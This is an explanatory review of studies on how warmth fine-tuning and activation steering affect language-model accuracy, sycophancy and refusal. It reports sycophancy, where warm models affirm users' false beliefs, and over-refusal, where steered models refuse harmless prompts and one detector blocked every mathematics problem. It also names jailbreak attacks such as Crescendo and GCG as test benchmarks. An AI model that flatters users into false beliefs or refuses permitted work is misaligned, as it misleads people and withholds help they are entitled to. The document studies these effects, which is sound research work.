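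Sadness affected the five models differently. In the detailed results of Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, it raised Qwen-32b's loss from 9.7 points to 20.8 and Llama-8b's from 0.3 to 13.0. It lowered GPT-4o's loss from 4.1 points to 2.3 and Mistral-Small's from 15.1 to 9.2.

In another set of prompts, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." These prompts test for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what users believe whether or not it is true, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. The warm models' error rate on these prompts was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The false belief accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points, because the gap, averaged over the same remarks, was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief.

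### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals, but the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tests. The preprint's detailed results explain most of the discrepancy. They give each model's accuracy, averaged over the four tests, in 18 conditions (nine kinds of context, each with and without a false belief).

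On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. Across all conditions, about a third of the 90 combinations show a loss of at least 10 points, and most of these involve Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest loss was 27.5 points, when a sad user stated a false belief to Qwen-32b. GPT-4o's losses generally ran from about 2 to 8 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the more vulnerable models in the harder conditions, and perhaps some losses on single tests that are hidden by these averages. For developers, 7.43 is a better estimate of the typical loss.

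Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in their announcement that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", without making clear whether they mean a relative fall or percentage points. Qwen-32b's largest fall in accuracy, from 76.8% to 49.3%, is 27.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms.

### What the standard benchmarks showed

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench to see whether fine-tuning had damaged the models more generally. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The table shows these results alongside the losses on the four main tests. Every figure is the change after warmth training, in percentage points.

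| Model | Main tests, plain question | Main tests, sad user with false belief | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | −0.3 | −15.1 | −8.6 | −1.9 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −13.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen-32b | −9.7 | −27.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama-70b | −4.8 | −10.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −6.9 | −2.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

If a developer had rejected any model that lost more than three points on any of the three standard tests, four of the five warm models would have passed. The one that failed, Llama-8b, had lost least on plain questions, while Mistral-Small, which would have passed, lost 15 points on those questions with no change in its MMLU score. Five models are too few to show that MMLU is systematically misleading here, but relying on it in this case would have led the developer to reject the wrong model.

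Ibrahim and colleagues treat Llama-8b's drop on MMLU as the only case where performance was not preserved. GPT-4o's drop from 84.3% to 82.2% is small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap, so it is probably real too.

The standard tests may have missed the loss because of their answer format. MMLU is multiple choice and GSM8K requires a number, whereas in the main tests the models could reply conversationally, which left room to reassure the user or take a doubtful theory seriously. The team also allowed more randomness in the models' answers to the main tests, and the subject matter differed. The study did not separate these explanations, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it remains open which features of a task trigger the loss.

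### Ruling out other explanations

Reply length explains very little of the effect of warmth on errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and a shorter reply has less room for the right answer. Longer replies did contain slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, but controlling for length in the regression only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

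Fine-tuning can also damage a model regardless of what the data contain. To test for this, the team trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and without emotion). The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and fell by as much as 13. On plain questions, Llama-70b's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.4% and Qwen-32b's fell from 82.6% to 81.4%. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested.

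This is strong evidence that neither the fine-tuning procedure nor the choice of conversations caused the losses in these three models. It also makes it less likely that the losses came from factual errors GPT-4o occasionally introduced while making the text warmer, which a check of 50 replies could easily miss. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most such errors would have carried over into the cold data, where they did no visible harm.

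The cold replies are also more concise and direct, however, so they are not a neutral comparison. Training on direct answers may itself help a model answer factual questions, as Llama-70b's improvement suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They did not cold-train Mistral-Small, the model with the largest loss on plain questions.

In the last control, the same three models received the warmth instructions as a system prompt (text placed before the user's message) with no further training. The losses were smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32b lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, but Llama-70b gained 4.4 points on plain questions. Asking a model to sound warm can therefore reduce its accuracy without any change to its weights, but does not always do so.

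Refusals are a smaller source of uncertainty. The team dropped refused questions from the analysis, except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama-8b and Llama-70b refused about 5% of the MedQA prompts, while their warm versions refused fewer than 0.5%. If the originals tended to refuse the harder questions, dropping those questions inflated their scores. This could explain a few points of the Llama models' losses on MedQA, but not the losses of Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b, which refused less than 1% of MedQA prompts both before and after training.

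### Lost capability, or a different choice

Many of these errors were on questions the model could evidently answer, so they do not show lost capability. The warm Qwen-32b answered 73.0% of plain questions correctly but only 60.8% when the user added a sad remark, even though the remark was unrelated to the question. The same remarks lowered the original Qwen-32b's accuracy by only about one point. The system prompt results for Qwen-32b also support this, because a prompt cannot remove knowledge from the weights.

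Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training changes how a model balances accuracy against other conversational aims. They suggest that models may learn to soften the truth from human writing, since people often do this to protect a relationship, and that the raters who supply human feedback may reward warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning on warm replies could amplify either pattern.

This account fits the errors that depend on the user's sadness or stated belief better than it fits the average loss of 7.43 points on plain questions, where the user expresses no opinion to agree with or feelings to protect. A warm model might still give an intriguing answer instead of a flat denial, as in the reply about Hitler, but that seems a less natural explanation for a wrong answer to a trivia question. Some of this loss may be a reduced ability to recall facts in open conversation. Asking the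 warm model the missed questions again, with an instruction to answer tersely, would help to show whether the knowledge is still there. If the model then answered correctly, the developer could look for better training examples instead of trying to restore lost knowledge.

### Whether warmth and accuracy can be trained together

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. They note that their tests may overstate the risk, because commercial developers may use more sophisticated training and users may rarely combine personal distress with a factual question. The tests could also understate it, because companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the study did, and the study covers only questions with clear answers. All five models date from 2024. The researchers propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training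 on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training examples matters. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on conversations in which blunt, sceptical users receive warm, calming replies. The models stayed warm and became harder to trick into harmful answers, but their MMLU scores fell modestly.

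Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct challenge in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the training conversations cause much of the damage that Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth. ShareGPT consists largely of long, meandering chats, whereas the tests consist of single factual questions, so a model trained on ShareGPT may do worse on the tests whatever its tone. To check this, Shi and colleagues trained models on the ShareGPT replies with their tone unchanged, a control that the original study lacked.

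They used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues, and three models of roughly 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Training on the unaltered replies lowered scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by an average of 6.3 points across the three models. Training on warm versions of the same replies lowered them by 5.9 points, so warmth did not add to the average loss.

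Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues report that the unaltered replies lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 14 points, but their starting score was only 39%, compared with 77.1% in the Oxford study. Their starting score was most likely low because their set-up did not prompt the model to write out its working, so the fall may be weak evidence about its arithmetic ability.

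Shi's findings are also hard to reconcile with the cold-trained models, which the main text of their paper does not discuss. If ShareGPT conversations were themselves harmful, cold training on them should also have reduced accuracy, and it barely did. Both results could still be right, because the cold-trained models were much larger than Shi's and were trained on far fewer conversations. Size also mattered in the RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, and Llama-8b's 8.6-point fall on MMLU likewise suggests that it matters. If so, the conversations cause most of the damage in small models, while the warm tone causes most of it in large ones. Someone would have to train a large model on the unaltered replies to confirm this.

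Shi and colleagues then tried to avoid the loss by choosing training questions that resembled the tests. They took 4,803 examples from ten datasets covering mathematics, medicine, safety, emotional support and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write a warm answer to each. After this training, none of the three models lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA, and several scores did not change.

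This is the best evidence so far that a developer can train a model on warm replies and keep most of its accuracy. However, the training examples came from the same kinds of dataset as the tests, so practice on similar questions may have offset a loss that would still appear on other kinds of question. The models may also have gained less warmth. CounselBench scores the empathy of replies to mental-health questions out of 5. The warm ShareGPT training had raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94, but the matched training raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. Shi and colleagues consider CounselBench a narrow measure of empathy, but these figures suggest that the models kept their accuracy partly because training had changed their tone less.

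In another version of the matched data, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, and warm only for emotional support. Training on these varied tones made all three models somewhat less sycophantic, while training on uniformly warm answers did so for only one. But the varied tones did not always preserve accuracy. Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 11 points with them and rose by 7 with uniformly warm answers.

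## Amplifying a refusal feature inside Phi-3 Mini

Activation steering can make a model less accurate even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified one feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The model refused far more harmful requests, but it also got many more exam and arithmetic questions wrong. For comparison, safety training halved one reasoning model's accuracy in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

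The study first appeared in November 2024. It is an early result on a small model, but it deserves close attention because the team ran several checks on where the loss came from.

### Finding the feature and clamping it

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on Phi-3 Mini's activations after the sixth of its 32 layers, using about 2 billion tokens of text. The text was mostly from the web, with some chat logs and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). They had trained autoencoders at several depths and chose layer six because the autoencoder there reconstructed the activations far more accurately than the others. This autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which at most 32 can be active for any token.

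To find a refusal feature, they asked Phi-3 Mini to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team then amplified each feature separately on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Amplifying feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from 58% to 97%, so they chose it for the main experiments. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main results, which may slightly overstate the steered model's performance, though hardly by enough to explain a gain of nearly 40 points.

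Clamping a feature means setting it to a fixed value $c$ for every token, whatever its natural value. The program changes entry $z_i$ in the autoencoder's list of features to $c$ and rebuilds the activation $x$ from the edited list. The program also adds back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder had failed to capture. Each feature contributes its value times its own direction $d_i$, so everything else cancels and the result is

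$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Clamping the feature to $c$ is ordinary activation steering with a strength that varies by token. If the feature is already close to $c$, clamping changes almost nothing. The change is largest on harmless questions, where refusal is least needed, because the feature is normally near zero there and clamping adds nearly the full amount.

### How the results changed with strength

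O'Brien and colleagues chose a clamp value of 10 as a balanced setting and 12 as one that prioritises safety. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it not to generate harmful content and to stop engaging with users who persist. They also tried attention steering, which makes the model weigh that system prompt more heavily. The table gives refusal rates on Wild Guard and accuracy on the two capability benchmarks, all in per cent.

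| Control method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33 | 6.03 | 68.80 | 82.50 |
| System prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 68.00 | 83.50 |
| System prompt and attention steering | 91.60 | 56.40 | 56.30 | 69.10 |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 58.62 | 69.98 |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 35.98 | 35.56 |

Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 points, but lowered MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by almost 13. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 more points, while refusals of safe prompts rose by 28, MMLU fell by another 23 and GSM8K fell by another 34. At 12, the model scored 36% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

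The system prompt barely affected accuracy, but it raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 11 points. It also did worse than steering on XSTest, a set of short questions that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 55.2% of the harmless questions with the system prompt, compared with 45.6% at a clamp of 12 and 21.6% with no control. Neither method was better on every measure here, although tests such as *AxBench*, which cover many more behaviours, have favoured prompting.

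Attention steering refused unsafe prompts about as often as clamping the feature at 10 did, and lost about as much accuracy. It uses no autoencoder, so a loss of this size isn't unique to sparse autoencoders.

The team also tested resistance to Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping the feature to 12 cut the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, and the system prompt cut it to 29.4%. But the paper's appendix gives 71.2% for what appears to be the same system prompt without steering. O'Brien and colleagues note that it is difficult to use a language model as the judge. The discrepancy is so large that these results can't reliably rank the methods against Crescendo.

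Clamping another candidate feature, 20528, to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by just over half as much as clamping feature 22373 did. It caused about an eighth of the loss on GSM8K, though MMLU still fell by 11 points. The team also clamped both features to only 4 and tested the model against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The success rate of strings built for Phi-3 Mini fell from about 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. However, the strings were optimised against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could optimise against the steered model might do better.

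### Explanations that the experiments rule out

The steered model over-refused on Wild Guard and XSTest, but this does not explain its lost accuracy on the benchmarks. Refusals would have counted as errors there, but O'Brien and colleagues looked for them in the model's answers and found none. The losses also extended well beyond topics that might trigger a refusal. At a clamp of 12, accuracy on MMLU's marketing questions fell from 89% to 41%.

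Most of the loss in accuracy came from amplifying the feature, rather than from the autoencoder itself. When the team ran the model on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations without clamping any features, it scored 66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K.

On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, although correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the four letters. This bias would lower the score even if the model could still work out the right answers. It can't fully explain the model's losses, though, because the score fell further on GSM8K, which has no lettered options. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 flats on each, and three quarters of the flats are occupied. The correct number of empty flats is 30, but the paper records the steered model's answer as 270. The paper doesn't include the model's working, so we can't tell from this example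 whether the model reasoned badly or skipped the reasoning.

In a variant of the experiment, the team multiplied feature 22373's existing value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 barely changed accuracy, but multiplying by 1,000 reduced the MMLU score to 0.26%. This is far below chance, so the model must usually have failed to give a valid letter or avoided the right one, which makes this a clearer case of a score that does not measure knowledge. The experiment also suggests that the feature is weakly active on ordinary exam questions, since multiplying zero would have changed nothing.

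The second check used a feature unrelated to safety. Feature 216, one of the 52 found in the Molotov refusal, makes the model talk about Western philosophy. When the team amplified it, Phi-3 Mini answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with remarks on Kant and the "noumenal" self, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature, so the loss is not specific to amplifying safety features.

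O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in feature steering more broadly. That is plausible, but both features came from the same autoencoder at the same layer of one model. It is unclear from this result whether the damage depends on what a feature represents or only on how far the activations move. Adding a random vector of the same length to the activations would help to show which.

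### The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

The team repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again at layer six. The main results mistakenly list the steered model's GSM8K score, 60.65%, as the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused as well. The appendix gives the XSTest figure as 8.00% at the same setting, the same as for the unsteered model, and as 6.80% and 9.60% at the neighbouring strengths. Steering at this strength therefore did not increase over-refusal on XSTest.

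With that corrected, clamping Llama's feature 28305 at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard from 59.81% to 79.97% and refusals of safe prompts from 3.07% to 11.85%. MMLU fell from 67.95% to 59.09%, and GSM8K from 78.85% to 60.65%. The trade-off also appears in Llama, then, but with much less over-refusal than in Phi-3 Mini.

The results at other strengths are more informative than this single setting:

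| Clamp on feature 28305 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81 | 3.07 | 67.95 | 78.85 |
| 1.5 | 72.81 | 6.88 | 65.56 | 81.43 |
| 2.0 | 76.53 | 8.47 | 63.38 | 76.57 |
| 2.5 | 79.97 | 11.85 | 59.09 | 60.65 |
| 3.0 | 82.23 | 16.19 | 53.13 | 7.05 |

At a strength of 1.5, the model refused 13 points more of the unsafe prompts, and its GSM8K score did not fall. When the strength rose from 2.5 to 3.0, the GSM8K score fell from 60.65% to 7.05%, while the MMLU score fell by only 6 points. A developer who tested one strength and assumed the next step up would behave similarly could lose most of the model's measured arithmetic ability.

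### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

If steering damages answers to harmless questions, a developer can try not to steer the model on those questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by adding a classifier that checked each prompt first. The program clamped feature 22373 to 12 only if the classifier labelled the prompt unsafe.

Steering only when a classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe preserved nearly all of Phi-3 Mini's measured capability, with 66.19% on MMLU and 84.69% on GSM8K. The model refused 9.10% of safe Wild Guard prompts, compared with 68.36% under constant steering. It refused 85.90% of unsafe prompts, 10 percentage points less than under constant steering, because the classifier missed some of them and so did not trigger the steering. The test was also favourable because the classifier came from the creators of Wild Guard.

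Once a classifier has flagged a prompt, the program could return a fixed refusal instead of steering the model. The advantage of steering is that the model may still answer a harmless prompt that the classifier flagged by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest using steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain.

Two months earlier, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, had built a detector from the model's own activations. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal direction $v$ and a second direction $c$, the condition vector, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They derived $c$ from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of ordinary instructions. At a chosen layer, the program measures how closely the activation $h$ aligns with $c$ and computes

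$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the alignment passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. A stricter threshold lets more harmful prompts through, and a looser one triggers more refusals of harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues searched for the layer and threshold that best balanced these errors on their training prompts.

On the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the instruction collection that had also supplied the harmless examples for the condition vector. The main experiments measured refusals, not benchmark accuracy, so they could not show how the detector would handle unfamiliar kinds of harmless questions.

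Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, later ran CAST on mathematics problems as a baseline for their own method. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Control method | Jailbreaks refused, average of seven attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.57 | 97.2 | 67 | 96 |
| Refusal direction always added | 100.00 | 71.6 | 2 | 1 |
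| CAST | 67.31 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.29 | 95.6 | 65 | 95 |

CAST also scored zero on both mathematics tests with a Llama model and a Gemma model. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which classified the problems as malicious and triggered refusals. The models presumably still had their mathematical ability, but users would have had no way to use it. The scores on XSTest, a standard check for over-refusal, gave almost no sign of the problem. These are results for a competing method, and a different threshold or a condition vector built with some mathematics among the harmless examples might have avoided the failure. Still, they show that a detector can concentrate the whole loss in one subject.

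### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer has no on/off switch. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda\Delta h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix fitted in advance. The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be close to zero on harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction on harmful ones.

For the first condition, Sheng and colleagues ran about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model. They found the directions in which the resulting activations were weakest, typically 60% of all directions, and made $\Delta$ respond only to those. Niu and colleagues applied the same null-space idea to weight updates. The method is approximate here because harmless activations in those directions are small but not zero. For the second condition, Sheng and colleagues fitted the rest of $\Delta$ by least squares on 2,000 malicious prompts,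 so that its output matched the refusal direction as closely as possible.

On these tests AlphaSteer preserved mathematical accuracy and the rate at which the model answered harmless questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 81% to 84% and MATH accuracy from 45% to 46%, while the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. All the mathematics scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each test had only about 100 problems, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance.

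The harmless prompts used to fit the matrix included 900 training problems from MATH, so the good mathematics scores show only that AlphaSteer protects a subject it has examples of. A harmless prompt unlike any of the 14,000 may produce activations in the directions that $\Delta$ responds to, which would steer the model somewhat towards refusal. With Llama, AlphaSteer stopped only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher, whereas adding the refusal direction to every prompt stopped all of them. Sheng and colleagues say AlphaSteer's effectiveness on larger models and reasoning models remains unknown.

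### Adjusting the strength for each token

A third approach adjusts the strength token by token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first posted in December 2025, describe a gate that a developer can attach to any existing steering method. If $t$ is a token's activation and $T(t)$ is what the steering method would turn it into, the program uses the mixture

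$$(1-g)\,t + g\,T(t).$$

The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a simple classifier at each layer. It estimates how much the activation resembles activations from examples of the unwanted behaviour. In the main experiments, 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences were enough to train the classifier.

In one demonstration, the team steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. When steered without the gate, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a remark about computer code. It continued with a story about an old man and his many children when the team added the gate and doubled the steering strength.

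The main tests measured toxic language, not refusals, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reported the least toxic setting that lowered MMLU by no more than 3% of the original score and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by no more than 5%. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity from 29.39% to 14.19%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.79%. MMLU fell from 74.19% to about 73% in both cases, so the gate improved control with about the same loss of capability.

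CAST, a conditional method that blocked every mathematics problem in one study, reduced toxicity on this model to 11.13% in another with no loss on MMLU. The two studies used detectors for different things, and the second team had excluded any setting that lowered MMLU accuracy too much.

If the gate's classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of text, its output stays near one half for every token. The method then partially steers all text, as ordinary steering does, with the same damage to harmless answers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because the method keeps some control over the unwanted behaviour. A confidently wrong classifier would be worse, because the method would steer harmless text at full strength and leave toxic text alone. Developers can skip layers where the classifier is inaccurate, but they can measure its accuracy only on the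 kinds of text they thought to test.

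## Automatic feature steering compared with a plain prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found their refusal feature by amplifying 52 candidates one at a time. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built Auto Steer, a tool that automatically searches for features for any behaviour a developer can describe. In February 2026, Sprejer and colleagues compared Auto Steer with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more but made them much less accurate.

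### How Auto Steer turns a request into edits

The developer types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates example texts with and without the behaviour, then uses Goodfire's sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish the two groups. It optimises a target value for each feature and returns a short list of edits, each pairing a feature with its value. The developer applies these edits while the model runs and leaves the prompt unchanged.

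If each edit clamps its feature, as in the Phi-3 Mini experiments, the edits add up to a single steering vector, and several modest edits can together move the activation a long way. The procedure that Sprejer and colleagues describe includes no check of whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

### Fourteen behaviours and 171 questions

Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 requests, ten for harmless styles (such as funny, concise or educational) and four for behaviours they considered relevant to safety (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading). They drew three questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and told the models to reason in writing before choosing an option, so that each response contained text to judge as well as an answer.

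Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions in four conditions: with no request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 5 for coherence, using a rubric for marking written test answers. It also scored behaviour from 1 to 5, using criteria that it had written itself for each request. These are the averages over all 14 behaviours:

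| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama-8B | Plain prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama-8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama-70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Llama-70B | Plain prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Llama-70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
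| Llama-70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Compared with the plain prompt, Auto Steer raised Llama-8B's behaviour score by 0.36 and lowered its accuracy by 19.9 points. On Llama-70B, it raised the behaviour score by 0.46 and lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. Compared with no request at all, the accuracy losses were slightly smaller, at 17.8 and 12.1 points, because the prompted models were slightly more accurate than the models with no request. That difference of one or two points may be noise.

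On Llama-8B, combining Auto Steer with the prompt scored better than Auto Steer alone on all three measures, so Auto Steer alone is not on the trade-off curve for that model. On Llama-70B, adding the prompt recovered 5.6 points of accuracy but weakened the behaviour, which is unexpected because the prompt was written to produce that behaviour.

### Large differences between behaviours

The results behind these averages varied widely by behaviour. Models tend to answer exam questions in a formal, analytical style, so responses with no behaviour requested already scored about 4.9 for "professional" and around 4 or more for "diplomatic", "analytical" and "technical", and steering could add little. The same responses scored only 1.0 to 1.2 for "humorous", "emotional", "empathetic" and "motivational", and Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5. Individual scores clustered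 at 1 and 5, so few responses scored near the average of about 3.3.

The loss of accuracy was just as uneven. On Llama-8B, Auto Steer left accuracy at 61.4% for "persuasive" and 60.8% for both "concise" and "diplomatic", about three points below the average with no request. With 171 questions, a gap that small could be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 33.3% for "emotional" and 32.2% for "humorous". For "educational" it fell to 24.7%, which is no better than guessing. A developer would have been unlikely to expect the largest of these losses there, because a request to be educational hardly seems to conflict with answering exam questions.

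Llama-70B held up better on average, but not for every behaviour. It scored 62.0% when steered to be "educational" and only 36.3% when steered to be "motivational", almost 50 points below its average with no request.

Sprejer and colleagues infer that the steering mechanism, more than the behaviours themselves, causes the damage, because prompts for the same behaviours left accuracy intact. That inference is reasonable only if the prompts produced the behaviours. On Llama-70B, the prompt raised the behaviour score by just 0.02, so its lack of effect on accuracy is unsurprising. On Llama-8B, the prompt raised the score by 0.20, compared with 0.56 for Auto Steer. A prompt that matched Auto Steer's behaviour score would have made a fairer comparison.

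### The default strength, missing answers and a single judge

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the steering strength that Goodfire recommends, which is what a customer would get by default. A weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that the default may also suit one of the two models better than the other, which could explain the smaller loss on Llama-70B.

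Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering strong enough to make the text incoherent also destroys the model's ability to reason about the question. They base this on a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy on both models, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Part of the correlation comes from counting missing answer tags as errors, because the responses without a tag were mostly incoherent and were automatically marked wrong.

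Responses with coherence scores near 1 were still correct 30 to 35% of the time, above the 25% expected from guessing, even with missing answers counted as errors. The steered models therefore seem to have kept some of their knowledge even when the judge rated their text almost unreadable. This would be of little use to a user, but it suggests that the fall in accuracy overstates how much ability the models lost.

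Nobody checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against human ratings. Its behaviour and coherence scores also overlap, because two of the five points for persuasiveness depend on a clear and coherent argument. Incoherent text would lower both scores, so Auto Steer may have pushed harder towards persuasiveness than its behaviour score suggests. The accuracy results do not depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgements.

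### Prompts that change behaviour and still cost little

The comparison of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues helps to answer the objection about weak prompts. They scored how clearly a response expressed a target concept, how relevant it was to the user's instruction and how fluent it was, each on a scale from 0 to 2. These are some of their results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on English instructions:

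| Control method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The prompts in the first row, which a language model wrote, moved the target concept by almost half the scale and barely affected fluency. A weak effect on behaviour is therefore not the only reason prompting does little harm to capability. The wording matters, because the fixed template expressed the concept less clearly and lost nearly three times as much relevance. Sprejer and colleagues tried only one way of putting the request into the prompt, and a better one might have changed Llama-70B's behaviour more.

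A-PSR steers at every layer and has learnt to adjust its strength for each token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that one version expressed requested personas better than prompting on all three models in one experiment, and that another version beat prompting on three of four models in a second experiment. Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR expressed the target more strongly than prompting, but they preferred prompting overall because A-PSR had more side effects when averaged across 11 kinds. A developer who cares mainly about a strong persona could reasonably choose A-PSR on the same evidence.

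Yang and colleagues also gave the 2-billion-parameter model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the model expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but with 11 of the 13 its answers lost more relevance than in English. The loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for the tailored prompt, and from 0.34 to 0.72 for HyperSteer, in which a second network generates the steering vector from a written description.

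### Personas, summaries and unwanted concepts

How well activation steering compares with prompting depends on the target. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Each steering vector was computed from 200 contrasting examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the results out of 100. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

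Bas and Novak suggest that steering can adjust a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed for a convincing impersonation. This would fit Auto Steer's strong effect on humour and emotion. However, steered responses often strayed from the question, scoring only 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

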